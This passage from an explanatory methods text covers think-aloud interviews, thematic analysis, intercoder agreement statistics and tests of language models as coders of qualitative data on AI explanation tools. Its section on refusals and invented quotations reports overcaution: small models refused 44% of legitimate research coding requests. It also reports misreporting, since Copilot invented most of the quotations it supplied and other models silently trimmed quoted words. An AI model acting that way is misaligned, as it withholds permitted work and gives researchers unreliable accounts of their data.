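The case for replacing interviewees is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but they cite earlier studies in which simulated answers resembled human interviews closely enough for a rough check. But those answers tended to be too complete and idealised, with little of the depth of lived experience. Other research they cite found that models can misrepresent social groups and understate the differences within them.

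A language model was probably trained on many correct descriptions of SHAP, so it may interpret the chart correctly where a tired doctor wouldn't. If it makes a mistake, nobody knows whether a doctor would make it too. Running more simulations doesn't solve this, because a hundred doctors simulated by one model share its knowledge and tendencies. They aren't independent participants, so a researcher can't put n = 100 into the formula.

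## How are transcripts turned into codes and themes?

Ten 40-minute sessions with the readmission chart would produce roughly 50,000 words of transcript. The researcher labels passages with codes and then combines the codes into themes, which are patterns of meaning that answer the research question. The usual guide is *Using thematic analysis in psychology* (2006), in which the psychologists Braun and Clarke divided the work into six phases. The article had more than 120,000 citations by the time they explained, in *Everything changes… well some things do*, why they had renamed the phases.

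### Coding eight remarks

The remarks below are invented. An imaginary doctor makes them while thinking aloud about the 74-year-old patient's SHAP chart.

| | Remark | First code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Two admissions, yes, I'd have said that." | agrees with his own view |
| 2 | "Kidneys, plus nine. Well, her bloods have been getting worse." | supplies a clinical reason |
| 3 | "Living with her daughter takes three off. Good, someone's keeping an eye on her." | credits the daughter with lowering the risk |
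| 4 | "Except the daughter's away until the end of the month." | family news missing from the model |
| 5 | "So if we sort her kidneys out, we get nine points back." | expects treatment to remove the bar |
| 6 | "Age. Can't do much about that." | nothing to act on |
| 7 | "Where's the drug I started on Tuesday?" | treatment missing from the model |
| 8 | "Anyway, I was always going to send the nurse." | had already decided |

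Before coding anything, the researcher reads all ten transcripts, checks them against the recordings and notes her first ideas. Braun and Clarke call this phase familiarisation. Checking matters because punctuation can change what a remark means. Remark 5 shows a doctor who misread the bar, but with a question mark at the end it would show one who was unsure what the bar meant.

In the coding phase, the researcher reads every transcript with equal care and assigns codes to any passage that might be relevant to her question. A passage can have several codes or none. She also keeps some of the surrounding talk, since remark 4 makes little sense without remark 3. By the end, she has a list of codes, with all the matching passages collected under each.

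Coding already involves judgement. Her code for remark 3 implies that the doctor thinks the daughter's presence causes the lower risk. A colleague might argue that the doctor read the −3 correctly and then made a friendly comment about the family.

Next she generates initial themes by working out which codes belong together. Some of the codes in the table are too narrow, so she merges them:

- Remarks 1 and 2 become "checks the bar against what he knows".
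- Remarks 3 and 5 become "reads a contribution as a cause".
- Remarks 4 and 7 become "has information the model lacks".

The codes for remarks 6 and 8 stay as they are. Merging codes makes patterns easier to see but loses detail. For example, the developers could add the new drug to the model because it is in the hospital's records, but the daughter's trip probably isn't written down anywhere.

Braun and Clarke suggest writing each code on a slip of paper and sorting the slips into piles, each of which is a candidate theme. Slips that don't fit any of these go into a temporary "miscellaneous" pile.

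She develops and reviews the candidate themes in two rounds. She first rereads the passages under each theme to see whether they share an idea. She then rereads all the transcripts to see whether the themes fit them as a whole and to code anything she missed. Themes often merge, split or disappear during this review. The result is a thematic map, a diagram of the remaining themes and how they relate.

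To refine, define and name the themes, the researcher writes down what each one covers and what it leaves out. If she can't do this in a couple of sentences, the theme needs more work. In the last phase, she writes up the analysis, choosing quotations and building an argument around them. She will often have to go back a phase, but Braun and Clarke advise stopping when further changes add nothing substantial.

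### Two rival themes

One candidate theme for the eight remarks is that the doctor checks the chart against his own judgement. He accepts the bars that match what he already thought (remarks 1 and 2), finds fault where he has better information (4 and 7), and had already made his decision (8). A rival theme is that he reads the chart as a list of things to fix. He expects treatment to win back nine points (5), skips age because he can't change it (6), looks for the drug he has just prescribed (7), and worries when the daughter's help falls through (4).

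The two themes lead to different advice for the developers. If doctors check the chart against their own judgement, the bars can stay as they are, but the chart should also show which information the model didn't have, such as drugs started this week. The chart might be most useful for patients whose predicted risk differs from the doctor's own estimate. If doctors read the chart as a list of things to fix, the bars can mislead them, because treating the kidneys may lower the patient's risk by much less than nine points, if at all. The developers should then say on the chart that the bars describe the model's calculation and not the effect of treatment, and perhaps show separately what the ward can do for the patient.

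Choosing only the first theme could leave a dangerous misreading in the product, while choosing only the second could hide that the chart didn't influence the decision. Remark 5 doesn't fit the first theme, and remarks 1 and 8 don't fit the second. The researcher therefore has to go back to the other nine doctors to see whether they also subtract points and whether anyone changed their mind because of a bar. She may keep both themes.

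She could also look for themes in the assumptions behind the remarks. Braun and Clarke call these latent themes, as distinct from semantic themes, which stay close to what people say. A latent theme here might be that the doctor thinks the bars describe the patient, when they describe the model. That would explain why he checks them against the patient's blood results, expects treatment to shrink them and is surprised that a drug is missing. This theme accounts for more of the remarks than either rival theme, but it is harder to prove because he never states the assumption.

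### Topics and themes

A researcher might group many interview remarks under "views on trust". Braun and Clarke call this a topic summary, which gathers everything people said on a subject, even if they disagreed. A theme in their sense has a central idea, such as "doctors trust the chart when it repeats what they already think". Unlike a topic summary, this makes a claim that the transcripts could contradict.

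Their example concerns disabled people shopping for clothes. A researcher would list steps, cramped rails and small changing rooms under "barriers". For a theme about ableism in the built environment, the researcher would use much of the same material to argue why those barriers exist.

By this test, the oncology study's "perception of credibility" and "perception of utility" are topic summaries, while "concept/execution gap" is closer to a claim. Topic summaries can still be useful, for example to a developer who wants a list of complaints about a screen and may not need an argument about what unites them. But if the themes repeat the interview questions, as in some of the worst examples Braun and Clarke have read, the researcher has sorted the answers without analysing them.

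Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, followed Braun and Clarke's method and produced a theme that makes a claim. They showed nine people without machine-learning training three explanations of a credit-card limit decision, one at a time, and asked four questions about each. Some questions could not be answered from the explanation, but participants rarely noticed and usually filled the gap with assumptions about how the explanation worked. Four of the nine treated the SHAP bars as showing how changing a feature would affect the prediction. One said that "those three features contributed negatively, so their values were low" and concluded that the values had to go up.

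The questions probably encouraged this. "Which three features had the biggest impact?" implies that the chart contains the answer. But the claim was specific enough to guide a design, and a topic summary called "misunderstandings" would have been much less useful for that. Participants often kept their misreadings even after seeing other explanations that contained the missing information, so Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that first tells people what the current explanation can't show. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot made participants better at recognising conclusions that an explanation didn't support.

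### Where codes come from

The codes for the eight remarks are inductive, which means the researcher created them as she read. In deductive coding, she would start from an existing theory or list. If her codes were trust, reliance, understandability and usability, she would file remark 5 under understandability and remark 8 under reliance. Deductive codes make it easier to compare studies, but they can lead researchers to miss unexpected findings. Remark 4, which may be the most useful thing the doctor said, does not clearly fit any of the four codes. Many researchers combine the two approaches, as in the study with heart specialists.

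Researchers who call their work thematic analysis also disagree about what makes it good. Braun and Clarke distinguish three schools.

| School | How researchers code | What they count as good work |
|---|---|---|
| Coding reliability | Several people independently apply a codebook written before coding or early on | High agreement between coders, usually measured with a statistic |
| Codebook | One or more people organise the data with a codebook and revise it as they go | A clear, consistent route from passages to findings, with or without an agreement statistic |
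| Reflexive | The researcher codes freely, and her codes change as she understands the data better | A thoughtful interpretation, methods that fit the aims, and openness about how her own background shaped the result |

A codebook gives each code a definition, rules for use and an example. For "reads a contribution as a cause", the rule might be to apply the code when a participant speaks as if changing a feature would change the patient's risk by the amount the bar shows, but not when the participant only reads the number aloud. Remark 5 would be the example. The rule would need another sentence to deal with Remark 3.

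Braun and Clarke's own method is the reflexive one. For the same reason that they reject saturation, they now avoid saying that researchers "search for" themes. They also argue that researchers can't coherently combine reflexive analysis with the practices of the coding-reliability school, though others disagree. In *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine*, Braun and Clarke (2024) reviewed 20 papers that cited them and found some incoherence in every one, such as worries about researcher "bias" in work that was supposed to treat the researcher's viewpoint as a resource. They judged the papers by their own reflexive standard, which some of the teams may never have meant to follow. Still, the review shows that readers can tell little about what a team did from a citation of Braun and Clarke.

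In evaluations of explanation tools, the choice between two coders and a single analyst should depend on the research question, as it does with saturation. Two coders can apply the same rule to misreadings of a chart, but a single reflective analyst may learn more about how doctors feel about sharing a decision with a model.

Three related methods are easy to confuse with thematic analysis. In qualitative content analysis, researchers usually work with smaller units, such as words or phrases, and often count them. Researchers use grounded theory to build a theory from the data, such as a theory of how doctors come to ignore a tool, although Braun and Clarke find that many people use only its coding procedures. In affinity diagramming, which is common among designers, a team writes observations on notes and groups them on a wall. This resembles sorting codes on slips of paper, but teams often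 do it in an afternoon, without coding full transcripts first.

### Thirty-nine people and a mushroom classifier

Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024), in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, ran one of the larger think-aloud studies of explanations. They trained a model that separated edible mushrooms from inedible or poisonous ones with 99.97% accuracy, then made slides explaining the model with descriptive statistics, SHAP, LIME, Anchors and counterfactuals. In Poland in early 2024, they interviewed 13 mycologists and mushroom enthusiasts, eight students with a computing background and 18 students from the social sciences and humanities.

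Two researchers independently developed codes from the material, and the team then related these to its research goals and built a codebook. Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues (2024) add in *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* that three coders agreed on changes to the codebook as they worked. The codes covered trust, emotions, colour schemes and knowledge of fungi, among many other topics. The team describes the analysis as reflexive, but the shared codebook, code counts and claim of saturation put it closer to codebook thematic analysis.

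Bobek and colleagues say that readers should interpret their results through two filters. The first is what participants put into words. A mycologist may notice that a chart leaves out smell but never mention it, which leaves nothing to code. The second is how the coder interprets those words. If the mycologist says "hm, stalk height" and stops, one coder might label it "uncertainty" and another "reflection time", both of which are codes in the study. Once the data has passed through both filters, Bobek and colleagues take how often a code appears as a sign of how much the subject preoccupied the participant.

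They also counted co-occurrences, meaning how often two codes appeared in the same passage. Among the experts, trust co-occurred most often with knowledge of fungi. This fits the idea that the experts judged the model by what they knew about mushrooms, but knowledge of fungi also overlapped with every kind of explanation and most other codes. A very common code will overlap with almost anything. If an expert's transcript has 100 passages, with 80 coded as knowledge of fungi and ten as trust, chance alone would produce about eight overlaps. Co-occurrence counts also don't distinguish positive opinions from negative ones, so "I trust it, because the gills matter" and "I don't trust it, because the gills matter" would count the same.

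### What the frequencies mean

Bobek and colleagues report several results for the 13 experts as percentages, but counts are easier to judge because each person accounts for 7.7 percentage points. All 13 experts (100%) said that toxicity depends on the species. Twelve (92.3%) voiced expectations, for instance about what the data should contain, and ten (76.9%) guessed at how the model worked or could work better.

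Counting the people who raised a point is more useful than counting the passages about it. If all 13 experts say that you have to identify the species first, that is strong and consistent feedback for whoever chose the model's inputs. Passage counts are much harder to interpret, partly because some people talk more than others. Participants also looked at 14 slides and answered similar questions about one chart after another, so someone with a single complaint could repeat it many times. Coders who divide the text more finely also produce more passages.

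Comparing groups is even harder because they had different things to talk about. The students also classified three mushrooms and rearranged the slides, while the experts did neither. The coded material included 26 notes that interviewers wrote after sessions, so some of the coded words weren't the participants' own. A code's name may not show what people thought, either. Codes for comprehensibility and codes for unreadability were both more frequent among the computing students than among the other students.

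A rare code can still be important. In one of Clarke's studies, which covered 26 television talk shows, the six key themes each appeared in between two and 22 shows. She chose them because together they answered her research question.

### When experts talked about fungi instead

The coders used the code "omission" when an expert talked about the biology or classification of fungi instead of interpreting a slide. Bobek and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The expert may not have understood the chart and tried to make up for it by showing knowledge of mushrooms. Or the expert may have refused to interpret the chart because its data were useless for identifying a species, and therefore for judging whether a mushroom was poisonous.

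The first reading calls for a clearer chart or some training. The second calls for better data, and a clearer chart would only make the model's shortcomings more obvious.

The other results don't settle which reading is right. The team coded passages from all 13 experts as "overwhelming", which suggests that they struggled. But in a questionnaire, the experts rated the explanations as fairly understandable and only moderately difficult, though they may have said so to protect their reputation as experts. Each reading could be true of different people, or of the same person on different slides. An interviewer could have separated the two by first asking, "Leaving aside whether it's right about mushrooms, what does this chart show?" The main question was instead what the experts learned from each chart about distinguishing edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, so it was reasonable to reply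 that you have to identify the species.

Bobek and colleagues write that only experts showed this behaviour, but the coders created "omission" and several related codes for the experts' transcripts alone. Unless somebody went back to the students' transcripts with the new code, its absence there is weak evidence that students behaved differently. The conclusion that experts didn't try to understand how the model reached its results is also too strong, because ten of the 13 guessed at how it worked.

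### What a report should disclose

Readers can make these criticisms because the team published a dataset, *XAI-FUNGI*, with the codebook, the slides, the interview questions, anonymised transcripts in Polish and the number of times each code appeared for each participant. Anyone who reads Polish could search the students' transcripts for omissions. Most hospitals couldn't release transcripts in which doctors discuss patients, but they could usually publish the codebook and the questions.

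Quotations should have participant numbers so readers can see whether five striking remarks came from five people or one. Xuan and colleagues also listed which participants made each assumption, so readers can see differences that a general statement such as "participants often misread the explanations" would leave out. Their table shows that all participants made the same two unsupported assumptions, but participant 3 made only one other, while participants 4 and 6 each made four others.

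Cases that contradict a theme belong in the report too. If one doctor in the readmission study changed his mind because of a bar in the chart, a theme about doctors judging the chart by whether it agrees with them has to account for him. Braun and Clarke advise being suspicious of any analysis in which every participant fits the pattern and the researcher doesn't explain why.

Many health journals ask authors to follow a reporting checklist. COREQ has 32 items for interviews and focus groups, including how many people coded the data, whether quotations identify the speaker and what relationship the interviewer had with participants. SRQR covers qualitative research of all kinds. Braun and Clarke object that both promote saturation and that COREQ mixes incompatible ideas, treating the researcher's influence as bias to remove in one place and as something to reflect on in another. They wrote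 the Reflexive Thematic Analysis Reporting Guidelines to replace both lists for reflexive work. They don't want researchers to use the guidelines as a checklist, since not every item applies to every study. They also want authors to describe what they did in each phase rather than just list the six phases, as many do.

Whichever list they follow, researchers should disclose any stake they have in the tool and any relationship with the participants. Bobek and colleagues acknowledge that teachers interviewed students, which may have affected what the students were willing to say. Someone who designed the readmission chart would probably rather report that doctors check it against their own judgement than that it misleads them about treatment, because the first theme points to a problem with the data and the second to a problem with the chart. A colleague who had no part in the design could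 draft themes from the same codes before seeing the designer's version.

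## Must coders agree, and can a language model do the coding?

The doctor who said "Living with her daughter takes three off. Good, someone's keeping an eye on her" may have misread the chart. If one researcher codes the remark as "reads a contribution as a cause" and another doesn't, the number of misreadings in the report depends on who did the coding. Many teams therefore have two people code the same passages separately and calculate how much they agree.

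### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of passages on which both coders made the same decision. It flatters them, because two people who assigned codes at random would still agree on some passages. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses the code. The numerator is how much the coders' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance, so perfect agreement gives 1.

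Suppose the researcher and her colleague each decide whether two codes apply to each of 50 passages. One code, "checks the bar against what he knows", is common, and the other, "reads a contribution as a cause", is rare.

| | Common code | Rare code |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 20 | 2 |
| Both say no | 20 | 42 |
| Only the researcher says yes | 6 | 3 |
| Only her colleague says yes | 4 | 3 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.88 |
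| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The researcher applies the common code to 52% of passages and her colleague applies it to 48%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would apply it to about 25% of passages (0.52 × 0.48) and neither would apply it to another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

Each coder applied the rare code to 10% of passages. By chance alone, both would apply it to 1% of passages and neither would apply it to 81%, so they would agree on 82%. They actually agreed on 88%, which is 6 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so kappa is 0.33.

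Raw agreement is higher for the rare code because most passages obviously have nothing to do with it, but kappa is lower because the coders disagree about where it does apply. They both applied it to only two of the eight passages where either of them used it. Methodologists call this combination the kappa paradox. Here the low kappa reflects a real problem, since each coder would report five misreadings and only two would be the same.

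Kappa is also unstable for rare codes. If the colleague had applied the code to one more of the researcher's five passages, kappa would have risen from 0.33 to 0.49. The same change for the common code would have raised it only from 0.60 to 0.64. MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* gives the usual labels of "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40 and "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60, so a single passage can change the label.

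Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead of agreement. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For the two codes in the table, alpha is 0.60 and 0.34, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful with messier data because it can handle three or more coders, passages that some coders skipped, and ordered categories. For example, if coders rate a doctor's confidence as low, medium or high, alpha can treat low versus high as a larger disagreement than low versus medium.

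Alpha doesn't remove the difficulty with rare codes. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives the rare code 0.85. Agreement on the same 50 decisions can therefore look poor or excellent, depending on the formula. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the four counts for each important code, because a single average over 30 codes may hide the result for the one that matters most.

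These agreement figures mean little if the coders have already discussed the passages. For teams that build their codebook by discussing disagreements, Virginia Tech's teaching page *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* recommends setting aside fresh passages for the coders to code independently.

### What agreement proves

O'Connor and Joffe (2020), in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, acknowledge that assessing intercoder reliability is controversial but argue that it can make coding more systematic and easier to communicate. In a study of an explanation tool, a colleague could read the codebook and then try to apply the rule for "reads a contribution as a cause". If she can't, the rule needs rewriting. If she can, another hospital could probably apply it to its own doctors and compare results.

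Braun and Clarke disagree. In the University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis*, they argue that high agreement shows that two researchers have learned to code the same way, not that their coding is accurate. They add that the codes in a codebook are often superficial because several people must be able to apply them consistently. In *One size fits all?*, they call attempts to demonstrate reliability meaningless in reflexive analysis. But they see value in coding alongside a colleague, who may notice what the researcher has overlooked.

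They are right that agreement doesn't establish accuracy. Two coders could follow the same bad rule, label every mention of the daughter as a misreading, and reach a kappa of 1. But low agreement is still informative. If two careful people can't agree on which doctors misread the chart, researchers can't yet report as a finding that seven of ten did.

McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) argue in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* that whether coders must agree depends on what the codes are for. Agreement matters when the codes are a result, for instance because researchers will count them, or when several people divide up the coding and have to be consistent. Agreement is usually unnecessary when coding is a step toward finding themes. They found agreement statistics in only about one in nine of the qualitative papers in their sample, which covered research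 on human-computer interaction and computer-supported teamwork from 2016 to 2018.

Teams still vary widely in whether and how they measure agreement between coders. One team reported full agreement on 12% of its data, the heart-failure researchers reported an alpha of 0.815 on eight of 15 interviews, and a team in 2026 declined to calculate any statistic. By McDonald and colleagues' test, the heart-failure researchers needed a statistic because they counted positive and negative passages. A team can defend not calculating one if its conclusions don't rest on counts.

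Leaving out kappa doesn't make an analysis thoughtful, though. *Performing Rigor* (2026) examines 919 publications that cite McDonald and colleagues, and warns that reflexivity is becoming a routine too. Authors describe their backgrounds, or defend their method in advance, without showing how they reached their interpretation.

### How model coding compares with human coding

A language model can code a transcript in minutes, which is tempting for a researcher with 50,000 words to code. Most tests compare the model's results with an existing human analysis of the same interviews.

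*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) uses interviews with 31 disabled university students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant as sources of support. A researcher with expertise in disability analysed the interviews using Braun and Clarke's six phases. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given background information about the study and worked through the same phases as separate tasks.

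The team then used adjusted mutual information to measure whether the two analyses had grouped the same remarks together. The score is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical groupings, and it doesn't depend on what the groups are called. It was 0.231 for themes and 0.225 for subthemes, clearly better than chance but far from identical. The human analyst had a theme about power and whether students felt in control. The model had no equivalent theme and spread those remarks fairly evenly over three of its own.

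Some of the losses were single words. One student worried that robots might have absorbed "sexism, racism, and ableism". The human code was "Concern over ableism and other biases", while the model wrote "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". The model left out "ableism", the word that mattered most in a study of disabled students. Software that scored how similar the paired codes were in meaning ranked this pair as the closest match, so two codes can score as very similar even when one omits something important.

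The human code wasn't always clearly better. Another student said that the robot had listened like a sounding board, then wished it would help with tasks such as writing an essay. The human code was "Sense of being listened to" and the model's was "Robot useful for practical tasks like emailing". The author who rated the codes thought the model's code left out the student's main concern. But the student did ask for practical help, which the human code leaves out, even if the model's code named the wrong task. The rater judged the codes for only six remarks and had helped design the comparison.

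A bigger gap is that no second person analysed the interviews. Two people using reflexive thematic analysis might also have scored about 0.23, so the study can't show whether the model did worse than a second person would have.

Models also tend to produce themes that are too general. *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which GPT-4o mini writes codes, revises them over several rounds and combines them into themes. The system records every step, so a researcher can trace a theme back to the quotations behind it. The team ran it on focus groups and interviews with families affected by two heart conditions present from birth, and compared its themes with those of human experts.

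For each generated theme, software found the expert theme closest in meaning and scored the match by cosine similarity, where 1 means that the software treats the two phrases as equivalent. The scores averaged 0.487 for one condition and 0.494 for the other. One of the highest scores, 0.620, was for matching the generated theme "Parenting & family dynamics" with the experts' "Change in parent role as child transitions". Despite that score, the generated theme is a topic that would suit almost any interview with parents, whereas a clinic could act on the experts' theme.

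Yi and colleagues warn that shared vocabulary can inflate these scores. "Balancing caregiving & professional responsibilities" scored 0.558 against "Partnership with the care team", although the two themes are about different things. The method also doesn't penalise the system for missing an expert theme entirely, because it only looks for the nearest expert theme to each generated one.

### Refusals and invented quotations

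In the third comparison, the models often failed to code at all. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, 2026) studied interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. Three human coders produced 41 initial codes and merged them into 11 final ones. The team then ran 118 experiments with two small Llama models, which they could keep on university computers to protect the data.

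"Percent captured" was the share of the 11 human codes that closely matched a machine code, and "percent relevant" was the share of machine codes that matched any human code. The larger model's best run captured all 11 human codes, but it produced 6,968 codes, of which 13.8% were relevant. With that many codes, some were bound to match. After software grouped the machine codes into 45 final codes, only four of the 11 human codes had a close match.

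The models refused an average of 44% of requests. The refusals were over descriptions of violence, references to sex and race, and a racial slur that the men did not use as an insult, even though the prompts explained that this was research. Sexual behaviour was one of the original study's main subjects. A hospital study could have the same problem when doctors discuss overdoses or suicide, so before looking at the model's codes, the researcher should count how many passages it processed.

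A code that a model produced but no human used could be a discovery or a mistake, so Zhu and colleagues checked a sample of these codes against the interviews. Of seven new codes from the smaller model, six lacked adequate support. One of the six was about gang affiliation, but the passages behind it were mainly about injuries and fights. The larger model did better. The interviews supported three of its seven new codes, including "Racial Profiling and Police Bias", and might have supported the other four.

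Invented quotations are easier to detect than invented codes. In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) gave Microsoft's Copilot five published sets of health research data in September 2024. On average, 58% of the quotations it supplied for each dataset were invented. It also took most of its material from the first two or three pages, although some datasets ran to more than 150. In the published human analyses, an average of 15% of quotations could not be traced. One team had released only 15 of its 54 interviews, so some of these quotations may come from the other 39.

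The Copilot test asked for a complete thematic analysis in one prompt, reported in no more than 800 words. In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli (2025) argued that this was a poor way to use a language model. He repeated the test on one of the datasets, where Copilot had invented seven of its eight quotations, but gave GPT-4o one interview at a time and separated coding from theme-building. All 21 quotations he sampled came from the transcripts.

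But four of the 21 had words missing. One speaker said a therapy programme never had "any childcare or school holidays or whatever", then called this something basic "we need to be able to provide". The model joined "never any childcare" to "we need to be able to provide" without marking the gap. De Paoli compares this to the trimming authors do for publication. In a think-aloud transcript, the missing words might be the hesitation that showed the doctor was unsure. *Evaluating Microsoft Copilot in Qualitative Health Research* also found that Copilot rephrased what participants had said and missed meanings they had only implied.

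All these models are weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so invented quotations and clumsy codes may be less common now. The comparisons would still be flawed with newer models, because most lack a second human analyst and rely on similarity scores that can be high for vague themes.

### The objection in principle

Some researchers would reject model coding however well it performed. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is an open letter on behalf of 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries. They argue that reflexive analysis requires a researcher who can examine how her personal standpoint shapes her reading. A language model has no such standpoint, and they say it produces text without understanding it. They reject its use in every phase, including initial coding, and also object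 on grounds of social and environmental justice.

Several replies accept part of this. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concerns about meaning, bias and environmental harm but thinks they don't justify a complete ban. She distinguishes AI-led analysis from analysis in which a person keeps authority over what the data mean. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, defend using AI as a support under close human control, much like the software researchers already use to organise their codes.

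*Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* suggests using a model for tasks such as proposing other interpretations of the data and finding cases that contradict the researcher's own. It also recommends that the researcher analyse some of the data herself and compare her results with the model's.

*Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) relies more on performance. Goh, who runs a company that sells AI for qualitative analysis, cites a study of 371 classroom transcripts in which a model reached 96% agreement with experts. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how common the codes were. If a code applied to 4% of passages, a model that never used it would also score 96%. His better example is a disagreement from the same study, in which the model accepted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument and the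 researchers decided they had been wrong to dismiss it.

Evidence of this kind doesn't refute the letter. If reflexive analysis is valuable because a person works through the material, a model that produces the same themes still hasn't done that work. But the letter's main argument has little bearing on a hospital that wants to know which doctors subtracted nine points for treated kidneys. The hospital needs the passage to support the code, and anyone can check that by reading it.

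### Where a model can help

A model is a reasonable second coder when the codebook is fixed. The researcher codes all the passages first. She then gives the model the codebook and one transcript at a time, without showing it her codes, and rereads every passage on which they differ. Markelius and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models reached substantial agreement when applying themes supplied in advance, but tended to overgeneralise when they had to create their own. A wrong code from the model does little harm here, because a person makes the final decision.

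Researchers who use a language model as the second coder should disclose this in their report. A high kappa would show that the model can apply the codebook, but both coders could still make the same mistake. Comparing two runs of the same model measures only the model's self-consistency.

Searching for contrary cases is another good use of the model, and probably the safest. If the researcher's theme is that doctors use the chart only to confirm what they already think, she can ask the model for every passage in which a doctor seems to change their mind because of a bar. Checking each result takes about a minute, and a single real case could overturn the theme. If the model finds nothing, she still has to look for herself, since it may have skipped or refused to process the passage she needed.

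The evidence doesn't support letting a model write the themes alone, choose quotations that nobody checks, or decide how many doctors misread the chart. A researcher who leaves the first reading to a model also loses the chance to notice things she never thought to ask about, such as the daughter's trip.

Confidentiality also limits the choice of model. The UK Data Service, which stores research data, let Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues use their password-protected version of Copilot but refused permission for Perplexity, another AI service, because of data security concerns. Transcripts in which doctors discuss patients need at least as much care. A hospital could run a small model on its own computers, but the small models run locally refused 44% of requests.

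## What do domain experts say about explanations?

In most interview studies, domain experts compare a model's explanations with their own reasoning, and they tend to trust the ones that match. A doctor who sees kidney function near the top of the readmission chart, for example, compares that ranking with her own judgment. Most of these studies come from hospitals and clinics, so it is less clear how far their findings apply elsewhere.

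### Trusting what agrees

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five psychologists from the nine-person team that screens applicants at a Danish online therapy clinic. The psychologists thought aloud while using an AI tool on four invented patients. The tool uses an applicant's questionnaires to predict whether they need treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. It shows how likely the applicant is to need each treatment, how uncertain the model is, and which answers count for and against the prediction.

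One psychologist said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", then added that both of them might be wrong. Another had seen nothing that conflicted with their own clinical judgement. Once the psychologists trusted the tool, an occasional disagreement did little to reduce that trust. One disagreed with it about specific phobias but said they trusted it no less. Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

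Agreement also mattered to the seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026). In 45- to 60-minute interviews, they discussed a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. They saw alerts for two patients, each with explanations from two methods that listed the three main factors. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but the second method didn't list it. For the other, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

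Twelve of the 14 said in some form that they trusted explanations that matched their own thinking. The conflict between the two methods bothered them much less. Three pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same decision, since a nurse will go and check the patient either way. One doctor preferred the second method because "it fits with my ground truth". It is unclear from the quotation which patient the doctor meant, but if it was the first, the explanation the doctor preferred had missed the cause of the alarm.

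Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians can tolerate conflicting explanations as long as the prediction is accurate. But both alerts in the study were correct. Clinicians on the ward don't know in advance whether an alert is correct, so conflicting explanations might be a useful sign that something is wrong. The researchers also conclude that explanations matter less as clinicians get used to a tool. This is a forecast, because each clinician took part in only one interview and none of the decision tools they had used before involved AI.

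### Accepting part of the advice

Agreement is harder to define when the AI recommends a treatment instead of making a prediction. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four sepsis patients from hospital records. The AI sorted patients into 750 groups by their condition. For each group, it recommended the doses of fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) that it estimated would save the most lives. Each clinician treated one patient without AI, one with a written recommendation, one with a written recommendation and a SHAP chart, and one with a chart of alternative treatments.

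In the transcripts, the researchers found four patterns in how clinicians responded to the AI. Some ignored it throughout, and some accepted at least part of its advice every time. Others took or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The fourth group negotiated, following some parts of a recommendation and changing or delaying others. For one patient, the AI recommended more fluid and more vasopressor, while most of the senior doctors who treated her without AI increased only the fluid. A negotiating doctor might give the fluid now and see whether her blood pressure recovers before giving more vasopressor.

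A study that records only "agreed" or "disagreed" would miss this. It could also make coincidental agreement look like the AI's influence, because for two of the four patients, the AI's advice matched what most senior doctors chose without it.

Clinicians rated the AI as more useful with the SHAP chart than with text alone, by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, but explanations didn't appear to change how often they followed its advice. This may be partly because the chart explained why the patient belonged to a group but not why the treatment suited that group. A doctor could recognise her patient in the chart and feel reassured without learning more about whether to give the drug. Clinicians also all saw the displays in the same order, so some of the higher rating may reflect growing familiarity with the system.

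### Is agreement a good reason to trust?

A doctor can have good reason to feel more confident when a readmission model agrees with them. Suppose the doctor and the model are each right for 80% of patients and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right for 64% of patients and both wrong for 4%, so when they agree, they are right 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time.

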